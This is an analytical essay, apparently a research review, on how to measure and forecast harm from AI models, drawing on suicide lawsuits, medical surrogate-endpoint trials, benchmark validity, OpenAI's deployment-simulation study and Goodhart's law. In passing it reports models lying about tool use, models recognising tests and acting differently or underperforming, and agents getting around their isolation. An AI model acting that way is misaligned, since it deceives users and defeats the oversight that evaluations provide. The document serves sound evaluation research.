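By June 2026, a court in San Francisco had grouped 12 lawsuits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion to combine them discussed eight of the cases, five of which involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

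Among a billion people with a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000, about 140,000 would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The fact that someone used ChatGPT before dying is therefore very weak evidence that it contributed.

The content of the conversations can be much stronger evidence. A lawsuit can reveal the full chat logs, which safeguards were active, and what the company knew about their weaknesses. A court can then decide whether the product probably contributed to a particular death. The parties dispute this in the case of Adam Raine, who died at 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, while OpenAI blames "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

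Even a clear verdict for the parents wouldn't show how often such deaths happen. Lawsuits leave out people who decided to live after talking to a chatbot, and families who never found the conversations. They also lag behind changes to the safeguards. The Raines sued before the October 2025 update, so their case can show what was wrong with the earlier safeguards but not whether the new ones work.

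### Whether to act without an estimate

JCOTS found little scientific evidence that particular chatbot designs cause emotional harm across the population, but still recommended legislation. It reasoned that some users have already suffered extreme harm, that companies have not shown enough commitment to voluntarily confirming that their chatbots are safe, and that a law could force them to release the data researchers need. It also recommended reviewing the effects of any law after it passes.

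Omary and Huddleston, who write for the libertarian Cato Institute, think that restricting chatbots could lead to deaths. They criticize the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would require chatbot users to prove their age and bar anyone under 18 from "companion" chatbots. They point out that about half of Americans with a diagnosable mental health condition never seek professional help, and that a chatbot may be the most reliable support some of them have.

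They cite a survey in which 13% of more than 1,000 adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health support, and over 90% of those found it helpful. In another survey of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 people volunteered that it had saved them from suicide. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but both surveys miss the worst outcomes because people who died could not respond. Lawsuits over deaths have the opposite gap, since they leave out people whom a chatbot helped.

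The two sides disagree more about what to do than about the evidence. The lack of a population estimate is a better argument against banning teenagers from chatbots than against improving the chatbots' answers. If chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause, a ban could increase deaths, but stopping chatbots from encouraging suicidal users would still be an improvement. Omary and Huddleston raise a fair concern that badly designed rules could lead companies to replace every sensitive conversation with a telephone number.

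### Outcomes that researchers could measure sooner

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists "evaluating outcomes that actually matter" as an unsolved challenge. Some of these outcomes happen after a chatbot's answer and before any death, and are common enough to study quickly.

One proxy is whether people contact a crisis service. Suppose 5% of flagged users do so within a week when ChatGPT words its recommendation one way, and 6% with another wording. A randomised trial would need only about 8,000 people in each group to detect the difference, and nobody would have to go without a recommendation. Researchers should count completed calls or chats, with users' permission, rather than clicks, because someone can click on a link and then close the page.

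The 988 study gives some reason to think that more contact with crisis lines could reduce deaths, but contact is an incomplete measure of success. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear involuntary hospital treatment. A follow-up survey could ask users whether they had spoken to a friend or a doctor instead, and whether they felt safer a day or a week later. Researchers would have to report how many people in each group didn't reply, since those in the most danger may be the hardest to reach.

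OpenAI could also study its Trusted Contact feature, which alerts a person the user has chosen. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* says trained staff review each case before ChatGPT sends an alert, which encourages the contact to check in. OpenAI could ask the user and the contact whether they talked and whether it helped.

Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists figures on parental alerts that OpenAI hasn't published, including how many teenagers have linked accounts, how long alerts take and how many crises they miss. Common Sense Media's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on new accounts without triggering any alerts. They eventually triggered some on accounts with weeks of relevant history. If, for example, a fifth of teenagers in crisis had linked accounts,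 ChatGPT detected half of those crises, and parents saw four fifths of the alerts in time, then alerts would reach parents in time in only 8% of all crises.

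## Proxies: when a stand-in measure can be trusted

A test score is a proxy for the harm a model does, much as calls to a crisis line are a proxy for suicide. Proxies avoid the main problems with outcome data. A model can answer 2,000 test prompts in an afternoon and give dozens of bad answers, while the harm those answers might lead to could occur once a year. Testers get the score before release instead of months after it. They can also give two versions of a model the same prompts, so outside events such as a new hacking tool or a news story can't explain the difference in scores.

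Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a surrogate endpoint. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that the incentives for using one are fewer patients, shorter follow-up and lower costs. Follow-up can be years shorter. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that, for one type of early breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only six years for 20% to have either died or had their cancer return.

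### Proxies by distance from harm

The table lists the main proxies for AI harm, starting with the one furthest from it.

| Proxy | What it counts | What must be true for it to track serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Bad answers to a fixed set of prompts | Real users ask similar things, and bad answers lead to harm |
| Red-team success rate | Successful attacks by testers | Real attackers have similar skills and patience, and their successes lead to harm |
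| Misbehaviour rate in real traffic | Bad answers or actions in ordinary use | The developer detects them, and a steady share leads to harm |
| Near misses | Events that could have caused serious harm | They share causes with the events that do |
| Minor harms | Small losses and injuries | They share causes with serious harms, and people report them |

Proxies further down the table require fewer guesses about how people will use a model, but they are rarer, slower and more exposed to confounding. Even a proxy close to harm can be unreliable. The Texas City refinery, for example, had a low injury rate before it exploded.

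Benchmarks are the most common of these proxies and the hardest to relate to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them and finds that 68% test only single exchanges. It describes the typical benchmark score as a proxy of a proxy, since a set of prompts stands in for safety and a number stands in for the model's answers. Halving a toxicity score, for example, doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users.

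As a partial remedy, the paper suggests multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. Requests about sexual content were about 119 times as common in a collection of real chats. The formula gives about one unrefused request per 100,000 messages for self-harm and 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match its own inputs.) The result is a better estimate of exposure than the refusal rate alone, but it leaves out how much harm each answer does.

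Safety engineers divide measurements into leading and lagging indicators. A lagging indicator counts things that have already gone wrong, such as injuries. A leading indicator measures the state of a system before anything goes wrong, such as the share of safety valves inspected on time. Some measurements are both. A gas leak, for example, is a late sign of bad maintenance and an early warning of an explosion.

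Benchmarks and red-team tests are leading indicators, while minor harms are lagging ones that may warn of something worse. AI developers could also use a simpler leading indicator, the share of conversations that a filter screens, which can show that a safeguard is running but not that it works. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, that share would have been zero from the start, yet the company took eleven months to discover that the filters were off.

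### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people's hearts produce extra beats that come too early. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that people with this kind of irregular rhythm have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, and US regulators approved them for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether they saved lives.

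The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was designed to find out. Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, says that 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

Each patient first tried the drugs openly, so that doctors could find one that suppressed the extra beats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by 30 March 1989, and doctors had found such a drug for 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Because they had all already responded to one of the drugs, the trial had a good chance of showing a benefit.

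After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The researchers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

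The trial continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the researchers changed the entry rules to recruit patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain from treatment. They stopped this part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

Doctors could hardly have discovered the danger from their own patients. At the trial's final rates, a doctor who gave encainide or flecainide to 20 such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months instead of 0.7 without the drug, and would have about an 18% chance of seeing none. A death wouldn't have seemed suspicious in a patient who had already had a heart attack. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so doctors couldn't have noticed the danger from less serious events either.

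### Why correlation isn't enough

Fleming and DeMets sum up the problem as "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A simple model shows how a treatment can improve a good predictor of death and still kill people. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000:

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with extra beats | 800, of whom 8% die | 200, of whom 13% die |
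| Patients without extra beats | 200, of whom 2% die | 800, of whom 7% die |
| Total deaths | 68 | 82 |

In both groups, patients with extra beats are more likely to die, so extra beats predict death. The drug reduces the number of patients who have them from 800 to 200, which by itself would prevent 36 deaths. But the drug also raises every patient's risk of death by five percentage points in some other way, which causes 50 deaths:

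change in deaths = −36 through the proxy + 50 by other routes = +14

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it can occur even when a proxy meets several of the formal criteria statisticians have proposed.

The best known of these criteria comes from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A good proxy should predict the outcome, and it should also capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. In simplified form, the second condition is

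P(harm | proxy, treatment) = P(harm | proxy)

Once we know a patient's proxy value, learning which treatment they received shouldn't change our estimate of their risk. (Prentice's full version uses the risk at each moment and the proxy's history up to then.) The drug in the example fails this test because, among patients without extra beats, 2% die on placebo and 7% die on the drug.

An AI model can fail it too. In the earlier example, the new model gave half as many dangerous answers, but the filter missed 5% of them instead of 1%. Each one was therefore five times as likely to reach a user, so counting dangerous answers made the update look safer than it was.

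Whether a proxy is valid also depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a suitable proxy for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a refusal benchmark might be suitable for comparing two ways of training a model to refuse, but it can't measure the benefit of banning criminals' accounts.

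Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a proxy can fail, all of which could happen with AI:

| Why the proxy fails | Possible AI example |
|---|---|
| It goes along with the harm but doesn't cause it | Careful developers make models that are both polite and hard to misuse, but making a model more polite doesn't stop hackers |
| The harm has other causes, which the safety measure doesn't affect | A model learns to refuse direct questions about poisons but still answers a series of innocent-looking ones |
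| The safety measure works in a way the proxy doesn't capture | Banning repeat offenders reduces fraud without changing the model's refusal rate |
| The safety measure has side effects | A chatbot ends every conversation about suicide, so it gives fewer bad answers but abandons people in a crisis |

According to Fleming and DeMets, side effects are usually the most plausible explanation when a proxy misleads in medicine. In a trial of women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. The researchers concluded that the drug had made the women's bones brittle.

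A proxy can also make a useful treatment look worthless. In a trial of children with a rare immune disorder, interferon reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on two laboratory measures of how well the children's cells killed bacteria. The original plan would have ended the placebo comparison too soon to measure anything except those two proxies.

### Validation across many trials

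The standard way to validate a proxy is to collect many randomised trials and calculate the treatment's effect on the proxy and on the outcome in each one. If the treatments that improve the proxy most also improve the outcome most, researchers can use the proxy to predict how a similar new treatment will affect the outcome. They measure the strength of this relationship with R², the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the proxy effects explain.

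Buyse and colleagues compare two proxies used in breast cancer research. The first is whether any tumour remains after treatment before surgery. Patients with no remaining tumour later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of other patients, so the proxy predicted individual outcomes well. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour clearance barely predicted its effect on long-term results (R² = 0.03).

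The second proxy is the time until cancer returns or the patient dies. Across eight trials of treatments for one type of early breast cancer, with 21,480 patients in total, it predicted effects on survival with an R² of 0.85. Researchers therefore have good reason to keep using it for similar treatments.

In medicine, a proxy can predict how patients will do without predicting the effect of a treatment, because healthier patients tend to do better on both the proxy and the outcome. Comparing AI models could mislead researchers in the same way. If models with better benchmark scores cause less harm, the reason might be that their developers also have better filters and stricter account checks. Researchers would have better evidence if they measured how each of many separate safety measures changed both the score and the harm.

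Even a strong relationship between a proxy and an outcome may not last. In advanced colorectal cancer, the R² between time until the disease worsened and survival was 0.98 in ten early trials, when patients had few other treatments available afterwards. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that newer treatments given after the disease worsens can weaken the relationship. An AI benchmark could similarly lose its validity when developers change their filters or attackers get better tools.

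AIDS researchers often used the count of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, as a proxy for whether a treatment worked. Fleming and DeMets report that the count improved significantly in seven of eight trials in which the treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of eight in which the treatment did neither. A significant improvement was therefore only 1.17 times as likely with an effective treatment as with an ineffective one. Someone who thought a drug had a 50% chance of working should have raised that to only 54% after seeing the count improve.

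### The circularity

Validating a proxy requires data on the outcome, and researchers usually want a proxy because they lack that data. Fleming and DeMets note that validation needs far more patients than an ordinary clinical trial, so researchers usually have to combine the results of several trials.

Researchers can't realistically meet this requirement for rare AI harms. In the earlier example, a developer needed 47 years to detect that one safety measure had halved a rare harm. Ten trials of that size, run one after another, would take 470 years. Researchers can combine trials that are too small to be conclusive individually, but they would still need far more incidents than anyone expects to see.

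The circularity is less of a problem when outcomes are merely slow to appear. Cancer researchers had to wait years for the deaths in those eight trials, but they can now use the proxy to judge similar treatments sooner. AI developers could do the same for common harms such as fraud, as long as their safeguards and attackers' methods don't change too much in the meantime. For harms too rare to count, there are three partial solutions.

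A developer could test whether a jailbreak benchmark predicts a more common harm, such as fraud, and then use it to judge safeguards against biological weapons. If the benchmark predicts fraud, it measures something relevant to real misuse, but the two groups of attackers may behave differently. Suppose a better filter reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds from 10% to 5%. If fraudsters try once and give up, their success rate halves. Someone determined to build a weapon might try 50 times. If the attempts are independent, that person's chance of succeeding at least once falls only from 99.5% to 92%. A benchmark that predicts fraud very well could therefore still greatly exaggerate the protection against the most dangerous users.

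**A nearer proxy.** Developers can check whether benchmark scores predict misbehaviour in real traffic, which is common enough to measure. If they do, one link in the chain is much better supported, but the link from misbehaviour to serious harm remains untested. Two good correlations don't guarantee a third. If a benchmark has a correlation of 0.7 with misbehaviour, and misbehaviour has a correlation of 0.7 with harm, the lowest possible correlation between the benchmark and harm is

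0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = −0.02

The benchmark could therefore be useless for predicting harm. In the heart trial, even non-fatal heart attacks, which seem more closely related to death than extra beats do, did not show that the drugs were killing people.

**The mechanism is understood.** If engineers know exactly how a safeguard prevents harm, such as by denying an agent permission to delete a database, they may not need to observe the harm. Relying on a mechanism is much riskier when it is only a plausible theory. Prentice cites a large trial that reduced patients' smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, all prominent risk factors for heart disease, but did not produce the expected fall in heart disease deaths.

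Philosophers draw different lessons about such theories from the heart drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts two readings of the case. The usual one, set out by Howick, is that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. Holman thinks the case mainly shows the influence of drug companies and doesn't justify ranking one kind of evidence above the other. He may be right that mechanisms deserve more credit in general, but many doctors believed the mistaken theory that suppressing extra beats would save lives.

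Even a well-understood mechanism can leave another route open, and engineers can prove that a particular route is blocked more easily than they can prove that no other route exists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had found a way around their isolation from one another.

Regulators sometimes accept an unproven proxy provisionally. The US drug regulator approved flosequinan for heart failure because it helped some patients exercise for longer, on condition that its maker complete a trial measuring deaths. In that trial, the drug increased deaths by 43%, and the maker withdrew it. Similarly, AI developers could introduce a safeguard against fraud provisionally and remove it if fraud didn't fall. They couldn't check a safeguard against biological attacks this way, because they would have no comparable trial.

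## How well pre-release tests predict behaviour after release

A safety test can predict a model's behaviour only if it measures something relevant to that behaviour. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what its users think it measures. A mathematics exam full of wordy questions has poor construct validity because it partly measures reading ability.

### What safety benchmarks measure

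Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 chat models by their scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and compared this with their ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table, 1 means more capable models always scored as safer, and −1 means they always scored as less safe.

| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
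|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. TruthfulQA scores correlate with general capability about as strongly.

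Roughly half of the benchmarks tracked capability this way, so a developer could improve those scores by training a larger model, without any safety work. The improvement may be real, since models with more knowledge repeat fewer myths. But in this sample, more capable models also tended to be more sycophantic and to know more about biological weapons. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since.

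Benchmarks for agents can also rank the same models very differently. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on 18 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and second to last on InjecAgent, which tests whether they obey instructions planted by an attacker. The two benchmarks test different things, so both rankings could be right. But AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, not on whether it refuses, so a weak model can look safe because it is incompetent.

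On the third benchmark, R-Judge, models read records of agents' actions and judge whether the actions are unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculate that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, better than five of the 21 models they tested.

### One refusal score or several?

A benchmark with a narrower aim might avoid these problems. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its datasets seemed to measure this. The average model passed 92% to 94% of the prompts in three of them, so those three now barely distinguish between models. The researchers therefore focused on the fourth, HarmBench, using results from 81 models on 398 prompts.

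Their first test was whether one number per model could explain which prompts it passed. They used item response theory, a standard method for analysing exams. In its basic form,

P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers fitted several versions to 80% of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best version with a single θ gave the actual results a typical probability of 72%. A version with three separate θs raised this to 77%. The three were for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

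Copyright differed most from the rest, probably because a model's ability to reproduce a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised that text. Even without the copyright prompts, though, two scores predicted slightly better than one.

The second test was whether a model's developer mattered once models had the same overall refusal score. If the score captures everything relevant, the developer shouldn't matter. Among 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, the developer still made a detectable difference on 13 prompts. When the researchers matched models on separate scores for the three types of prompt, a detectable difference remained on only one. Models with different strengths had probably received the same overall score. The separate scores, which come from the same prompts, may also have hidden real differences between the developers. The groups are small, and AI judges scored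 all the answers.

A single score that combines copyright prompts with other types can hide a large difference in safety. A model that passes 90% of the other prompts and 40% of the copyright prompts scores 77% overall. A model that passes 70% of the other prompts and all of the copyright prompts gets the same score, even though it fails three times as many of the requests that could hurt someone.

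Some developers seem to rely little on published safety benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their own safety evaluations use red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is.

### Replaying real conversations

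OpenAI has turned its user logs into a test that makes forecasts, which it can check after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with users' identities removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
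3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have an AI grader check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool.
5. Use the rate of each misbehaviour as the forecast for the new model.
6. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations. About 700,000 of these took place after the release of GPT-5.4 and served mainly to check the forecasts.

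Developers most need to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

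The two methods differed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these involved extremism, where the challenging prompts gave no direction because every model had a failure rate of zero on them. A sample of ordinary conversations still contained a few failures.

Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results. The simulation got all four right, which guessing would do one time in 16. The other nine come from releases the researchers analysed afterwards.

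The simulation might also reveal new problems. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues say an automated review of simulated replies would have found this before release, but they consider this limited evidence because it involves only one, fairly common behaviour.

### Where the forecasts failed

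The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour no better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three (p = 0.66).

The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 column is also the forecast if we assume no change.

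| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and OpenAI could have used it to see that the problem was about to triple. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so a developer relying on it would have expected the problem to almost disappear, when it was also about to triple.

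Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where behaviour changed a lot. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the assumption of no change in eight. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and picking them afterwards guarantees that the assumption of no change was wrong for them. The same selection affects the result of 12 out of 13. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20, and the challenging prompts did so in 16.

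The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would do well on this measure, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They therefore couldn't have fitted the forecasts to the results, but the revised forecasts came too late to inform the release. The original forecasts did not significantly beat either the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

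The revised forecasts beat the challenging-prompts baseline, with p = 0.006. The researchers then found a mistake in how they had calculated that baseline, and correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047. They disclose all this and say the corrected result should not count as confirmation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered without mentioning that they were revised.

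The largest errors may be fixable. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates should have matched the real ones, but some were far off. Most of the largest errors therefore came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since dealt with what they suspect is the main cause, and forecasts for later models could confirm whether that worked.

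### What the comparison validated

The same kind of AI grader produced both the forecast and the "actual" rate. The study therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict what its grader will later flag. If the grader misses half of all lies, a forecast of 50 per 100,000 can match an observed rate of 50 while the true rate is 100. If a new model is better at lying, the forecast and the observed rate could both fall while users are deceived as often as before. For several kinds of misbehaviour, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal what the model is doing.

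Even a grader's correct verdict does not measure harm. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) used an AI judge to rate chatbots' advice on health and money from 1 (dangerous) to 7 (very safe). The average score was about 5 when the judge had no information about the user and about 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example in debt with a chronic illness and little support. The gap did not close when the prompts included the details that users said they would mention. The study is exploratory, but it suggests that a grader that sees only the conversation can miss what makes an answer harmful.

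### The conversations left out

The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The study excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data for improvements, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and everything sent through OpenAI's programming interface or its coding agent, Codex. People with something to hide may well prefer temporary chats, and much of agents' riskiest work probably happens outside ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

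Agent sessions are also harder to replay, because letting an unreleased model act on real files and websites could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool use, an AI judge could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. Forecasts for agents therefore look feasible, though realistic sessions don't guarantee accurate forecasts.

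OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In 100 million messages, a failure just below that limit would still happen almost 500 times. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. The method also replays a single reply, so it can miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

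### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. They used five OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates of misalignment in private traffic.

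The forecasts were rough but useful. They correlated with the real rates at 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Williams and colleagues report that, for three of the models, predictions using WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat did much worse for misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times those in other categories. They also report an average error of only a factor of 3.6 across all kinds of misalignment, most of which they class as agent-related, so the two figures must come from different calculations. The weakness is unsurprising, since most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

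Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97) with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Ordinary conversations may therefore help predict how a model would behave in high-stakes situations, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mainly reflect general quality, the same problem Ren and colleagues found in older benchmarks. They also acknowledge that the OpenAI model used as the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models.

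### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in tests than after release, so the results may not predict its later behaviour. Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of conversations it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. An evaluation that it always detects will underestimate the first rate by a factor of ten. A test could also overestimate the problem if a model behaves worse in scenarios it classifies as fictional.

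Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by asking GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests were recognisable because they contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

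A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. References to being evaluated appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 27% of tests designed to reveal scheming and about 0.02% of real conversations. The share of tests it noticed could be higher, since a model can notice a test without writing that down. Noticing a test also doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

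Replaying ordinary conversations largely avoids this problem for everyday misbehaviour. It helps less with the most serious dangers, because very few real users ask for help with a biological weapon or give an agent the chance to escape its developer's control. Testers have to invent those situations, and models may recognise them as tests.

### From test scores to harm

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in the world. Bengio and colleagues say the gap exists because many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in real use, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might fail. Models also sometimes do worse in tests than they could, which can hide a dangerous ability.

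In one example, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have missed the increase in errors.

Deployment Simulation narrows this gap for common misbehaviour in chats, but it examines only the model's replies. No study has turned up in the AI research literature that links models' evaluation scores to the harm those models later caused, though one could exist elsewhere.

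Yu and colleagues estimate how often teenagers get poor answers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These figures combine test results with assumptions about use and severity, and nobody has checked them against what happened to the teenagers.

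A proper study would also need many models. Wang and colleagues calculate that a comparison of 19 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.62 or stronger. Even if researchers knew exactly how much harm each model had caused, they could easily fail to detect that a test was moderately useful.

Fraud would be a sensible place to start because it is common enough to count. Before each release, a developer could register a forecast of confirmed fraud cases per million users. Afterwards, it could publish the number that investigators found without using the grader used for the forecast.

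## Goodhart's law: how a proxy becomes the target

A test that predicts harm well may stop doing so once a developer trains models to pass it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or training processes optimise for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first.

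Campbell's law is mainly about people who manipulate a measure. Goodhart's law is broader because it also covers measures that fail when people optimize for them honestly.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. Suppose a model's score on a safety test is its true safety plus an error, and both follow a normal distribution:

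score = true safety + error

expected safety above average = score above average × V/(V + E)

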